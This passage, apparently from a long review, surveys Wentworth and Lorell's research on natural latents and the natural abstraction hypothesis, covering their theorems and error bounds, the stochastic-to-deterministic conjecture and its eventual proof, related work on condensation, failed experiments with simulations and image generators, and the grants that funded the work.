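Wentworth and Lorell tested the idea on a standard data set with four measurements for each of about 150 iris flowers. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. The program assumes that the measurements are independent within a cluster, so mediation was exact in both models. They added up the redundancy errors and the uncertainty about each flower's cluster, and calculated that Bob's label for a flower should leave at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and that hers should leave at most 0.44 bits about his. The actual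 uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both directions, compared with 1.57 bits without the other label.

The calculation seems sound, but the test was easy. Alice and Bob used the same program on the same flowers, and mediation held only because the program assumed it. In real irises, longer petals tend to be wider even within a species. The two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Alice and Bob were also given the same four measurements, while people have to work out which features to compare.

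A second model is meant to build up concepts from simpler ones. It represents a teacup as a set of particles moving through space. The cup's shape stays the same, so the particles' positions at any one time are enough to determine it. If the cup moves around unpredictably for long enough, the particles' early positions give no information about their much later ones except the shape. The shape is therefore a natural latent over time. The cup's path is a natural latent over the particles, since they all move together. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that nouns such as "teacup" refer to clusters of shapes, while verbs and phrases such as "free fall" refer to clusters of paths.

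They called this model hand-wavy, and it has serious gaps. It doesn't specify which features of a shape to use for clustering. When a room contains several objects, the definition gives one latent for all their shapes together, so the model can't yet separate the teacup from the table.

Natural latents may also contain much more than people mean by a word. One commenter gave the example of "human". Women resemble one another in ways that other humans don't, as do children and members of an ethnic group, so a latent that makes individual people independent has to include information about every such group. The natural latent for dogs likewise includes what their genomes have in common, about 1.2 gigabytes of information that nobody remembers and most people have never seen. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the argument from limited memory doesn't explain why people would organise their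 thinking around a quantity they mostly don't know, and listed this as an open question.

Another commenter asked how the theory could apply to a single dog, given that no one atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Wentworth agreed that requiring recovery from any single part is too strict in this case. But the weaker condition, which requires recovery when any one part is missing, is too loose, since people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. He wanted a condition between the two, perhaps that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough. The obvious version of this fails, because someone could design a code in which any 2% of the parts reveal a message but smaller samples reveal nothing.

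### Too many natural latents

Even if natural latents are unique for a given set of parts, the world can be divided into parts in endless ways. One commenter argued that an agent in the real world would end up with a "fractal of latents", most of them as unimportant to people as an obscure species of microbe. People who want to communicate with an AI or understand it would need to ignore nearly all of these, and the theory provides no way to choose which to keep. The features that cats have in common may also not be the ones that matter to a given agent, such as a mouse that mainly needs to know how to avoid cats.

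The reply was that some latents are natural over much more of the world than others. The common features of cats are spread over all the cats on Earth, while one cat's genome is spread only over that cat's cells. Without other information, an agent should expect the more widespread latent to be more relevant, but it should change its mind if it learns, for example, that it will be living with that cat.

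This is a weak starting point for ranking latents. The common features of an ocean bacterium are spread over far more of the world than those of cats, yet hardly anyone has a word for them. The ranking depends mostly on the exception for an agent's own circumstances, which varies with where the agent is and what it wants. Another commenter went further and doubted that anyone could characterise human concepts except as whatever a human brain happens to learn. Words such as "behind" and "contaminate" imply a person with a viewpoint or preferences, which are not properties of the things that person is looking at.

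## From forum posts to formal papers

In 2022, Wentworth planned a paper that relied on a proof that turned out to be wrong. He and Lorell eventually wrote one about natural latents instead. They prepared it for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment, and dated the draft 17 March 2025. In September they posted a thoroughly revised version under the same title to arXiv, an online repository of research papers.

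Wentworth and Lorell called the old version of the paper "mediocre" when they introduced the new one. The old version used stochastic natural latents, which may contain random noise of their own, and this added an "ugly and confusing caveat" to everything in the paper.

The caveat concerned the assumption, which Wentworth and Lorell labelled "pesky" in the March draft, that Alice's and Bob's latents are connected only through the observations. Alice could meet this condition by replacing her latent with a fresh draw, but the guarantee then applied to the fresh draw, not her original latent. The guarantee was also weak. If Alice's latent was the temperature of a gas plus the result of a coin flip, Bob's latent would contain everything that hers revealed about the gas, but he still couldn't work out the value of hers because he had never seen the coin flip.

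Latents without noise avoid these problems. Wentworth and Lorell had already defined them in 2024, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, but kept noisy latents in the first paper because they worried that the stricter definition would exclude too many real cases. By September 2025, they thought they had proved that it wouldn't.

### What Alice can guarantee

The September paper concerns two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of coin flips. It makes three assumptions:

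- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂.
- They give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about anything else.
- Each person's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent.

Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can guarantee this if and only if she could work out her latent from either observable alone. Writing A for her latent, there must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

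A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

A latent that satisfies this condition as well as mediation is a deterministic natural latent.

Suppose someone picks a red-backed or a blue-backed pack of cards at random, draws a card, puts it back, shuffles and draws another. Either card shows the pack's colour, and the first card otherwise doesn't help predict the second. The colour is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent, and any latent that Bob uses to explain the connection between the cards must contain it. More generally, an exact natural latent over two observables exists only if they are independent given the value of some perfect constraint between them. The same kind of constraint appears in the Telephone Theorem.

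Most constraints are imperfect, so the theorem allows for errors. Write B for Bob's latent and δ for its mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | B). The redundancy errors are now entropies: ε₁ = H(A | X₁) and ε₂ = H(A | X₂). The bound is

H(A | B) ≤ δ + ε₁ + ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error, and they prove it by manipulating causal graphs. The bound also follows from nearly the same reasoning as the one for stochastic latents. Given B, X₁ can add at most δ + ε₂ bits about A, and given both B and X₁, at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty about A remain.

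The stochastic derivation needed the condition to limit the redundancy terms. In the deterministic case, these terms are entropies such as H(A | X₂), which cannot increase when someone also learns B, so the condition is unnecessary. In practical terms, if H(A | B) is 0.1 bits, someone who guesses the most likely value of A from B will be wrong at most 5% of the time. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* restates the theory in terms of mutual information, which is equivalent to using graphs.

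In the example of Carol's coin, A can be the majority side in her first batch of 1,000 flips, and B the coin's bias. The bias mediates exactly and the first batch determines its own majority, so the only error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority that remain after seeing the second batch. The bias must therefore determine the majority to within 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.041 bits. The simpler formula in the paper gives a bound of 0.12 bits.

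The argument that no weaker condition would suffice comes from *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* and is applied here to two parts. Bob may use either X₁ alone or X₂ alone as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone.

This argument depends on Bob possibly having very odd concepts, such as a concept of a coin that is a complete record of its first 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the weakest possible "absent further constraints". If Alice knew that Bob's memory was limited, weaker conditions might be enough. After three flips, for example, no natural latent exists, but Alice and Bob may well both be thinking about the coin's bias. Since the agenda is about minds with limited memory, the conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

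They are also hard to apply to continuous quantities. A coin's bias has endless digits, and no batch of flips determines them all, so H(A | X₁) is infinite. The paper gives the bias of a die and the temperature of a gas as examples of natural latents, but they meet its definition only after rounding. Rounding adds further error, because two close estimates can round to different values.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest a use for the theorem outside AI. A scientist who wants a concept to survive the next scientific revolution could check whether it is a natural latent over two parts of the world that current theory predicts correctly. If it is, any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are connected will have to contain the concept in some form. But the theorem requires the predictions to be identical. General relativity and Newtonian gravity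 only nearly agree about most planets, and the earlier million-bit cable example shows that near-agreement isn't always enough.

The paper states all the theorem's assumptions in one place, with full proofs and error bounds, which answers much of the 2023 reviewers' complaint about precision. It does less to address their other complaints, as it contains no experiment and its only numerical example is Carol's coin. It offers two informal arguments on whether minds actually converge: a predictor with limited bandwidth should tend to keep the smallest latent that mediates, and a reasoner that has to cope with missing inputs should tend to track the largest one that is redundant. Information theorists have studied close relatives of both conditions since the 1970s, when Gács and Körner measured the most information that someone could work out from either of two variables alone, and Wyner measured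 the least that makes two variables independent. The paper's five references include neither work. It lists the two men's profiles on the forum LessWrong where most papers name a university.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell's worry about generality centered on whether they could confirm the conjecture that a system with an approximate stochastic natural latent also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

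If the stochastic latent is exact, it is easy to show that the answer is yes. By redundancy, someone who sees only X₁ has the same beliefs about the latent as someone who sees only X₂. Either person can calculate this whole set of beliefs, so it can serve as the new latent. Suppose the old latent was the colour of the pack of cards plus a coin flip. Anyone who has seen a card believes either "red, and heads or tails with equal probability" or the same with blue, so the new latent is just the colour. With an approximate latent, the two people's beliefs differ slightly, and the construction fails because it treats slightly different beliefs as different values.

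In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* described a set of coins, each labelled with its bias. Someone tosses one coin 200 times and counts the heads, then repeats this with the same coin. Given the label, the two counts are independent, and either count gives about the same estimate of the label, so the label is roughly a stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because a count of heads can't reveal every digit of the label. The commenter thought the label's first binary digit, which shows roughly whether the bias is above one half, would be deterministic.

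That digit is nearly redundant, but it accounts for only about a third of the connection between the counts. If every bias is equally likely, a finer division does better. The table's second-to-last row divides the first count into nine ranges, which are narrower near 0 and 200.

| Latent | Definition | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors, added (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
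| The exact bias | stochastic | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Above or below one half | deterministic | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Nine ranges | deterministic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| A constant | deterministic | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

In this case, the penalty for removing the noise is only about 0.2 bits. The conjecture was that the penalty is always limited in this way. In May, Wentworth and Lorell announced another bounty, of $500 plus $500, for the related question of whether there is always an approximately deterministic latent that contains everything redundant in a system, even if it doesn't mediate.

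Nobody else claimed the first bounty. On 22 August, after four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected it to be the foundation for basically all their later work on natural latents, partly because it had a practical use. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data, since any three variables qualify if each pair is independent given the third. With the new theorem, researchers who found such a trio would know to calculate the constraint that connects the variables.

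The proof began by replacing the latent Λ with a new one, Λ′, resampled from P(Λ | X₂). Given X₂, X₁ then provides no further information about Λ′. According to their earlier theorem on resampling, the other redundancy error would grow by only a limited factor.

The next step was to adjust Λ′ until no error could shrink without another growing. It then followed by calculus that any two values of the latent that were both possible for the same value of X₂ gave the same probabilities for X₁. Merging two such values increased none of the errors. After all such merges, each value of X₂ allowed only one value of the latent, so the latent was a function of X₂.

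A commenter on the proof gave an everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Once the temperature is known, the mirror reveals almost nothing more about the person's skin, and for someone who can see the mirror, the skin reveals almost nothing more about the temperature. The deterministic latent would probably just be whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs up. (The example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as fog.)

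### The flaw and the repair

The theorem on resampling was false. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw after the September paper appeared, and Gillen reported it in a comment on the forum. The paper's own theorems don't use the result, but its claim to generality relied on it, and Wentworth and Lorell added a note withdrawing that claim. They had found earlier that the merging step doesn't always work without the resampling, so the rest of the proof wasn't enough on its own.

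As a small example of what goes wrong, suppose a machine has a fault one time in a thousand, and two warning lights both come on when it does. Half of all faults are electrical, but the lights don't show which. One time in a million, only the first light comes on by mistake, and equally often only the second does. Let Λ be 1 if there is an electrical fault and 0 otherwise. Leaving out either light loses about a millionth of a bit of information about Λ, so Λ is very nearly redundant.

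Suppose we redraw the latent using only the second light. When that light comes on by mistake, Λ′ equals 1 with probability one half. Someone who sees only the first light, which is dark, would have given this a probability of about one in two million, a surprise of 21 bits. In the original system, a false alarm never meant an electrical fault, and the largest surprise was 1 bit, for someone who saw the light and gave even odds on a fault. Resampling therefore makes the redundancy error about 11 times as large, or about 21 times if false alarms happened only once in a trillion times. The factor has no upper limit, whereas the withdrawn proof had given a factor of 9.

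This doesn't refute the conjecture, because "the second light is on" is a good deterministic latent for the machine. The problem comes from the KL divergence, which can grow without limit because of a single event that someone thought nearly impossible.

Lorell showed that the resampling theorem does hold for another measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average instead of with each other. The average gives an event at least half the probability that either distribution does, so no event can add a penalty of more than 1 bit. The square root of this divergence behaves like a distance, in that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If both redundancy errors are ε, the detour for the resampled latent has three stages, each of length at most √ε, so the new error is at most (3√ε)², or 9ε. Resampling approximately preserves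 mediation under this measure too.

That wasn't enough to fix the proof, because an error can be tiny in Jensen–Shannon divergence but huge in KL divergence. If two computers that are supposed to be independent both store the same random million-bit message one time in a thousand, this adds about 1,000 bits to the KL divergence but no more than 0.001 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Wentworth and Lorell also salvaged a result for the KL divergence. Redrawing a latent using one observable, then redrawing the result using the other, causes a total divergence from the original distribution of at most the sum of what each redraw would cause separately, so the new distribution predicts the original system well. But the proof required a bound on the new latent's own errors, and the KL divergence is not symmetric.

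Gillen and Harwood then worked on the conjecture themselves. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reported that if a latent is a function of the two observables together, its redundancy errors are at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂), because someone who knows X₁ needs at most H(X₂ | X₁) more bits to know both observables. For instance, if two memory chips store almost the same data, any quantity calculated from both is nearly redundant. They also studied observables that each have only two possible values. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* followed in January 2026.

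Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026. He had spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)].

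The left side is the sum of the deterministic latent's errors, and the brackets on the right contain the stochastic latent's errors. Another researcher had already independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, and the proof also covers that version.

Lorell's value for C was 1,771. Other people, also using AI models, soon lowered it to 698 and then to 96. One of them also proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. C can't be less than about 1.95, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

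The theorem's usefulness depends heavily on the size of C. For the two counts of 200 tosses, the stochastic errors add up to 1 bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 96 bits. A constant latent, which explains nothing, has an error of only 2.7 bits. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds only half a bit to the information the counts share, so it would take about 187 doublings before the theorem guaranteed anything better than a constant latent. If C were 2, the guarantee would already be slightly better than that at 200 tosses. For now, the theorem is informative only about systems where the information shared by the parts is much larger than the stochastic latent's errors.

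By late 2026, the conjecture was known to be true, but nobody had a proof that people could easily follow or a practical method for constructing the deterministic latent. A stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. The AI model Claude supplied the counterexample, which starts with a random bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. A latent that reveals the original bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank mediates slightly better than a constant, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.005 bits. For any deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant, those errors add up to at least 0.47 bits, because a function can't reveal something only 1% of the time.

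Researchers also disagree about how much the conjecture matters. Wentworth and Lorell had treated it as a bottleneck, but one of the people who extended the new proof considered it a fun challenge that wasn't especially important to the wider agenda.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* describes how to organise information so that it is easy to retrieve. Demski introduced it to the forum in November 2025, in *Condensation*, and noted that its goals and methods resemble Wentworth's. Ordinary information theory deals with how briefly someone can write down everything they may need to record, while condensation also covers how much they will have to read back when a question concerns only part of it.

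For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of two random bits, one that they share and one that is private. A good filing system uses three notes, one for the shared bit and one for each private bit. Answering a question about X₁ requires reading two notes, or 2 bits, which is exactly the entropy of X₁. The same is true of X₂, and a question about both requires 3 bits. If the filing system had one note for all of X₁ and another for the private bit in X₂, a question about X₂ alone would require reading 3 bits instead of 2.

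With two observables, the shared note in a filing system this efficient is a deterministic natural latent. If the shared note and X₁'s own note together take no more bits than X₁ itself, neither can contain anything that isn't in X₁, so the shared note is a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it is a function of X₂. The totals also imply that its length is H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂), which equals the mutual information I(X₁; X₂). The shared note therefore mediates between the two observables, meaning that it accounts for everything they have in common.

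The theories diverge when there are more than two observables. *Research directions in condensation* describes a set of dice with random biases, where each observable gives information about some of the dice but not others. Suppose one recording contains rolls of a red die, another contains rolls of both the red die and a blue one, and a third contains rolls of only the blue die. The first recording gives no information about the blue die, and the third gives none about the red die. So no latent that explains the connections between the recordings can be worked out from each recording alone, and there is no natural latent over all three in the stricter sense that the September paper uses. The weaker sense, which allows one recording to be left out at a time, gives a latent that combines both biases. Condensation represents each bias separately and links it to the recordings it helps to explain.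 This partly solves a problem that natural latents have with a room full of objects, where the theory produces one latent for all their shapes.

Eisenstat uses the term "contribution relation" for the link between a note and the observables it helps to explain. *Condensation and Relevance* compares it to a library's card catalogue, where readers can look up which books to fetch. Some information is easy to find in this way, such as the date of birth on an identity card, but the quality of a painting is spread over the whole canvas. Natural latents are designed to pick out information spread over many places, but their definition doesn't cover how anyone would look it up.

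Both theories aim to show when different minds will share concepts. Eisenstat's theorems identify when two agents' latents will correspond, given that each agent organises the same variables efficiently. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, from March 2026, set out to make what it said was the first mathematical comparison of the two theories. Condensation still assumes that the agents already share a list of variables, as the agenda has since its early days.

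It is also at an early stage. Harwood (2026) wrote in *Condensation* in November that he and several people he had spoken to had found Eisenstat's paper hard to read. He began working through its definitions line by line, leaving the main theorems for a later instalment. *Research directions in condensation* also calls for better-developed examples to which the theorems would apply.

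## Attempts to compute abstractions in simulations and neural networks

In April 2021, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a type of experiment for each of the three claims in Wentworth's hypothesis. To test abstractability, researchers would simulate something realistic in detail and count how many numbers it takes to summarise the information that reaches distant parts of the simulation. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether people recognise those summaries. To test convergence, they would train neural networks in a simulated world whose abstractions they already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the networks. Wentworth hoped to alternate between such experiments and theorems until he had his "thermometer" for abstractions.

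All of this depends on a program that can calculate the abstractions in a simulation. The obvious method is to average over every possible value of the noisy variables that lie between two distant parts. In general this is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, which have no known fast solution. A full probability table of the answer would also take far too much space. Wentworth reasoned that a more compact form must exist, because brains don't have room for such tables either.

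### A network of 50,000 variables

Wentworth started with linear-Gaussian networks, where the calculation is easy. Each variable in such a network is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise. He pictured a solid object whose small pieces push on one another while heat jostles them. For *Computing Natural Abstractions*, from April 2021, he built a flat mesh of 50,000 such variables with random weights, each linked only to its neighbours. He then picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and measured how many numbers from one were enough to predict everything predictable about the other.

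The method uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two variables rise and fall together. Suppose two thermometers at one end of a building and two at the other are related only through the boiler that heats both ends. When the boiler's output rises by one unit, the first pair rise by 1 and 2 degrees, and the second pair by 3 and 1. A table of covariances between the pairs then has 3 and 1 in its first row and 6 and 2 in its second. The rows are proportional, so a single number, an estimate of the boiler's output, summarizes everything the first pair's readings can be used to predict about the second's. For larger tables, a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition produces a list of "singular values", and the number of nonzero values is how many numbers the summary needs.

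For Wentworth's two neighbourhoods, the list began with about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. He treated anything below roughly a hundred-millionth of the largest value as probable rounding error, which left three quantities, though he put the maximum at seven. Comparing the first neighbourhood with a third also gave about three. Two of these were almost the same as in the first comparison, with correlations of about 0.996, so nearly the same summary of the first neighbourhood was useful for both of the others.

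When Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of variables on its edge grew but the size of the summary stayed flat. The summary was therefore not just a list of the edge variables, even though all the information that leaves the neighbourhood has to pass through them.

This is the agenda's clearest positive computational result, though the setting was favourable. Weaker weights would have let noise destroy all the information over a distance, and stronger ones would have let a single pattern dominate the whole network. Wentworth chose weights on the boundary between these cases because he expected small summaries to be hardest to find there. When he instead linked the variables at random, so that any two were only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and often differed between vantage points. He argued that physical systems rarely have so many long-range links.

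The arithmetic also limited what the test could detect. In the second comparison, the largest singular value was 750 billion, so the cut-off excluded a value of 2,239, along with any real signal it may have contained. The variables didn't represent anything, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would recognise the summaries.

### From linear systems to chaos

Wentworth set aside six months for the project and hoped to extend the method by treating each small region of a more complicated system as approximately linear. In his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this plan "ran straight into a brick wall". The problem was chaos, which he believed was central to abstraction because it determines which information gets wiped out. Chaotic systems keep returning close to earlier states, which can't be seen by looking at one small region.

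A linear approximation can fail to show that a system loses information. Suppose the number of cells in a colony doubles every hour, and so does the angle of a pointer on a dial, which wraps around after a full turn. Over any small range, the two systems behave identically, since each doubles every difference. Someone who counts the cells after ten hours can work out how many there were at the start, but 1,024 different starting angles lead to the same final angle. A linear approximation leaves out the wrapping that causes this loss.

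A commenter on Wentworth's update thought he had given up on simple systems too quickly. The commenter argued that not all useful systems are chaotic, and that the Telephone Theorem doesn't need chaos to explain how information gets lost. Wentworth could have tried intermediate systems next, such as linear ones with feedback loops. This seems right, and trying such systems would have kept some experiments going while he worked on the theory.

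Wentworth went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". He soon worked out that information is perfectly conserved only when exact constraints carry it, but he dropped the idea because he wanted results about systems with randomness. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested layers, he realised that the amount of information passing through them must level off, and that the condition he had dropped describes what happens when it does. This became the Telephone Theorem, which let him look for constraints instead of averaging over the noise.

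By the end of the six months, he felt "very close" to a program that would take in a simulation and output its abstractions. The design relied on the maximum-entropy form, whose proof later failed. He had aimed to have efficient algorithms by mid-2022 but missed that target.

### The Game of Life and handwritten digits

In December 2022 Wentworth wrote that he and Jeffery Andrade had both made smaller attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, which "basically did not work". The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. People who watch it soon start talking about "gliders", patterns of five cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

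Gliders make the game an attractive test, because they are abstractions that people recognise in a world with very simple rules. But a glider soon leaves the cells it started in, so a method that summarises a fixed group of cells could fail to capture it. Wentworth's work on causal graphs had run into a similar problem with fluids. He reported the failure in a single line and didn't say whether the gliders' movement was the reason.

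The other attempt used a small neural network trained on the MNIST dataset to generate images of handwritten digits. Wentworth calculated "local" natural abstractions in it and said this worked quite well. He published neither the method nor any images, so nobody else could judge the result.

### An image editor

Natural latents seemed to remove the main theoretical obstacle, which was approximation, so Wentworth and Lorell turned to the gap between theory and practice in late 2023, several months after the outside reviewers had complained about the lack of experiments. They wanted to build a product because users would quickly notice if the theory's concepts didn't match their own. They planned an image editor that would find natural latents among the internal variables of a standard image-generating network and let people change those instead of the pixels.

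*The Plan − 2023 Version*, which Wentworth wrote during the project, explains why he thought such an editor needed a theory. Researchers who edit a network's concepts usually start by guessing which internal pieces represent them, such as single neurons, directions in activation space, or simple components of the weight matrices. The chosen pieces then turn out to be "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth attributed this to the guess, whereas many people conclude that networks are hopelessly complicated. He compared their conclusion to modelling an organism as a decision tree, finding that the tree has to be enormous, and blaming the organism. Natural latents were supposed to let researchers calculate which pieces represent a concept instead of guessing.

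They called their approach a "speedrun", a video-game term for finishing as fast as possible. At each step they tried the easiest and crudest option, hoping that it would work or that they would learn from its failure. After three or four months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from it. *The Plan − 2024 Update* calls the project "a pretty major mistake".

They probably learned so little because of the shortcuts. With so many crude approximations to the theory, they couldn't tell whether the fault was in the theory itself, one of the approximations, or the network they had picked. The failure is therefore weak evidence against natural latents, though it does suggest that the definition wasn't yet close to usable. Goodfire's *painting with concepts* lets users edit concepts inside an image generator by a different method.

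When a reader asked about the editor's apparent step backwards from the digits experiment, Wentworth said that the two had achieved about the same degree of success and that "our bar was just quite a lot higher this time around". He had counted the digits experiment as a success if an edit moved anything in the image in any natural way, but he and Lorell wanted the editor to allow edits like moving one person's head.

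These goals differ in kind as well as difficulty. An image of a seven contains one object, and tilting it or thickening its strokes gives another plausible seven. To move a head, an editor has to separate it from the shoulders, the background and everyone else in the picture. The theory was weak at this kind of separation because its definition gives one latent for everything in a scene. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth says that natural latents can now separate objects and their parts "to some extent". The method looks for components of the overall summary that are each natural over different physical pieces of the system, as an electronic circuit might divide into wires and transistors. Neither he nor Lorell has shown the method working on photographs.

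### Fluids, and a second image project

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, again with a product in mind. A weather simulator divides the air into blocks. Halving the width of the blocks takes about 16 times as much computation, because there are eight times as many blocks and the simulation needs twice as many time steps. Programmers therefore keep the blocks large and write formulas by hand for the average effect of the smaller swirls inside them. A program that could determine automatically which averages matter at each scale might make existing fluid simulators obsolete.

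By the end of that year, the project had produced nothing notable, and the two were working on another image generator, which they said they might write about later. The 2025 update reports no results from either project. By then, their main focus had moved to finding the next piece of theory.

That update also lists gaps in the theory that would have held back a fluid simulator. Natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the density and momentum of a region, but they reveal little about the law itself. The theory also provides no way to fill in realistic details once the high-level variables are known. A program that redraws a small patch of fluid first needs realistic details for the patch's boundary, and nobody working on the agenda knows how to generate them. A simulator that moves between scales needs both the laws and the details. The lack of such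 a simulator therefore doesn't show that natural latents are wrong, only that they weren't enough to build one.

None of these attempts got as far as the 2021 plan's test of convergence.

### Images or language

Wentworth chose to work with image generators, while most interpretability researchers study language models. He called the field's focus on language models a mistake. He wanted to learn which patterns in the physical world a network had picked up, so he wanted data as "close to the metal" as possible, and words are already high-level summaries that people have made.

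He explained this to sceptical readers with the example of people and dogs. A researcher who studies a language model may find a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog", but then has to work out what it implies about actual humans and dogs, which is complicated. Someone who studies an image generator has to start with the edges and textures that make up a dog. Once she finds a relationship between the human and dog parts of an image, she can learn something fairly direct from it, such as where dogs tend to be in relation to people.

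One interpretability researcher replied that for most current work, the subject matter of the training data hardly matters. In the researcher's view, the field was looking for general laws, such as when networks become modular or how they correct errors in their own signals. These laws should be much the same in language and image networks, because text and images are both closely tied to the structure of the universe. Wentworth answered that he cares whether an AI kills physical humans, not whether something writes the words "kill all the humans". The researcher objected that interpretability was nowhere near answering such questions. Wentworth saw this as the problem, and thought the field had trouble connecting the inside of a network to the outside world largely because it studied language models.

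Another critic said that images are messier than text. An image is a grid of coloured dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, while text corresponds much better to the concepts people use. To reason about a chair in an image, people first have to recognise it from the dots, whereas text already names it. The reply was that this processing may be the main thing researchers need to understand to relate a network's internals to its environment.

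For testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth seems to have the better argument, and there is another reason for it that he didn't give. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so finding the concept "dog" inside it may show only that it has absorbed human vocabulary. Finding the concept in a network that learned from unlabelled video would be much better evidence that different minds arrive at the same concepts. Many image generators don't meet this standard, because they learn from captioned pictures and people choose what to photograph. His argument is weaker as advice to the whole field, because the most capable AI systems are built around language models, and researchers who want to make those systems safe have to study language models at some point.

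Readers also disagreed about whether larger models are easier to interpret. One commenter had heard that more interpretability techniques work on large, capable language models, perhaps because their representations are more structured. An interpretability researcher doubted this and would have bet weakly that larger models are harder to interpret. Another reader suggested that the methods work best on models between these extremes, because models weaker than GPT-2, a language model from 2019, are too primitive to reason in ways people recognise, while very large ones can store exponentially more concepts as they get wider. If scale does help, Wentworth and Lorell might have done better with a much larger image model, though it would have cost more to run.

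Wentworth worried more generally that findings about any current network might not matter for later ones. His example was a future system that in effect simulates a whole society of speakers talking to one another. A discovery about how a language model handles words might still be true of such a system, but the words would relate very differently to what the system does in the world. He saw this as a reason to take evidence from many kinds of system.

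A reader of the 2024 update asked why Wentworth hadn't turned to artificial life or computational biology, where researchers already study how to find boundaries and higher-level structure in living things. Wentworth agreed that biology was one of the main areas where his tools should apply, but he didn't think those fields had done much to close the gap between theory and practice. A commenter on the 2025 update compared his approach to that of Aristotle's followers, whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples straight to general principles. The commenter had tried sorting human concepts by hand and found that the category of natural latents included things that seemed importantly different, such as a particular object and a category like "tree". He recommended studying individual words in detail before generalising, which would be slow but wouldn't require an algorithm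 for calculating abstractions, the step where the agenda's own experiments kept getting stuck.

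## Funding and collaborators

Wentworth is an independent researcher, so grants have paid for much of this work. Public records show six grants to him between 2019 and 2025, worth about $753,000 in total:

| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
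| Late 2021 | A private funder, on the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendation | $50,000 | Six months of general research |
| September 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $180,000 | A year of research on applications of natural abstraction |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | Agency and natural abstraction |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $258,000 | General support |

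The Long-Term Future Fund distributes donations to projects meant to improve the long-term future, many of them in AI safety. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund to decide where some of his donations go.

The grants' purposes move from theory to tools to applications, and finally to no particular project. They reflect what Wentworth planned, and progress toward practical use was slower. The 2021 grant was for tools, but that year's work mainly produced the Telephone Theorem. The 2022 grant was for applications, but most of what he published over the following year was theory, including the Lightcone Theorem. He and Lorell didn't start on the image editor until late 2023.

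The Long-Term Future Fund sent Wentworth's request for general research money to a private funder because the work might fall outside what the fund could support as a charity (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). The fund planned to make similar grants itself in future.

### The funders' reasons

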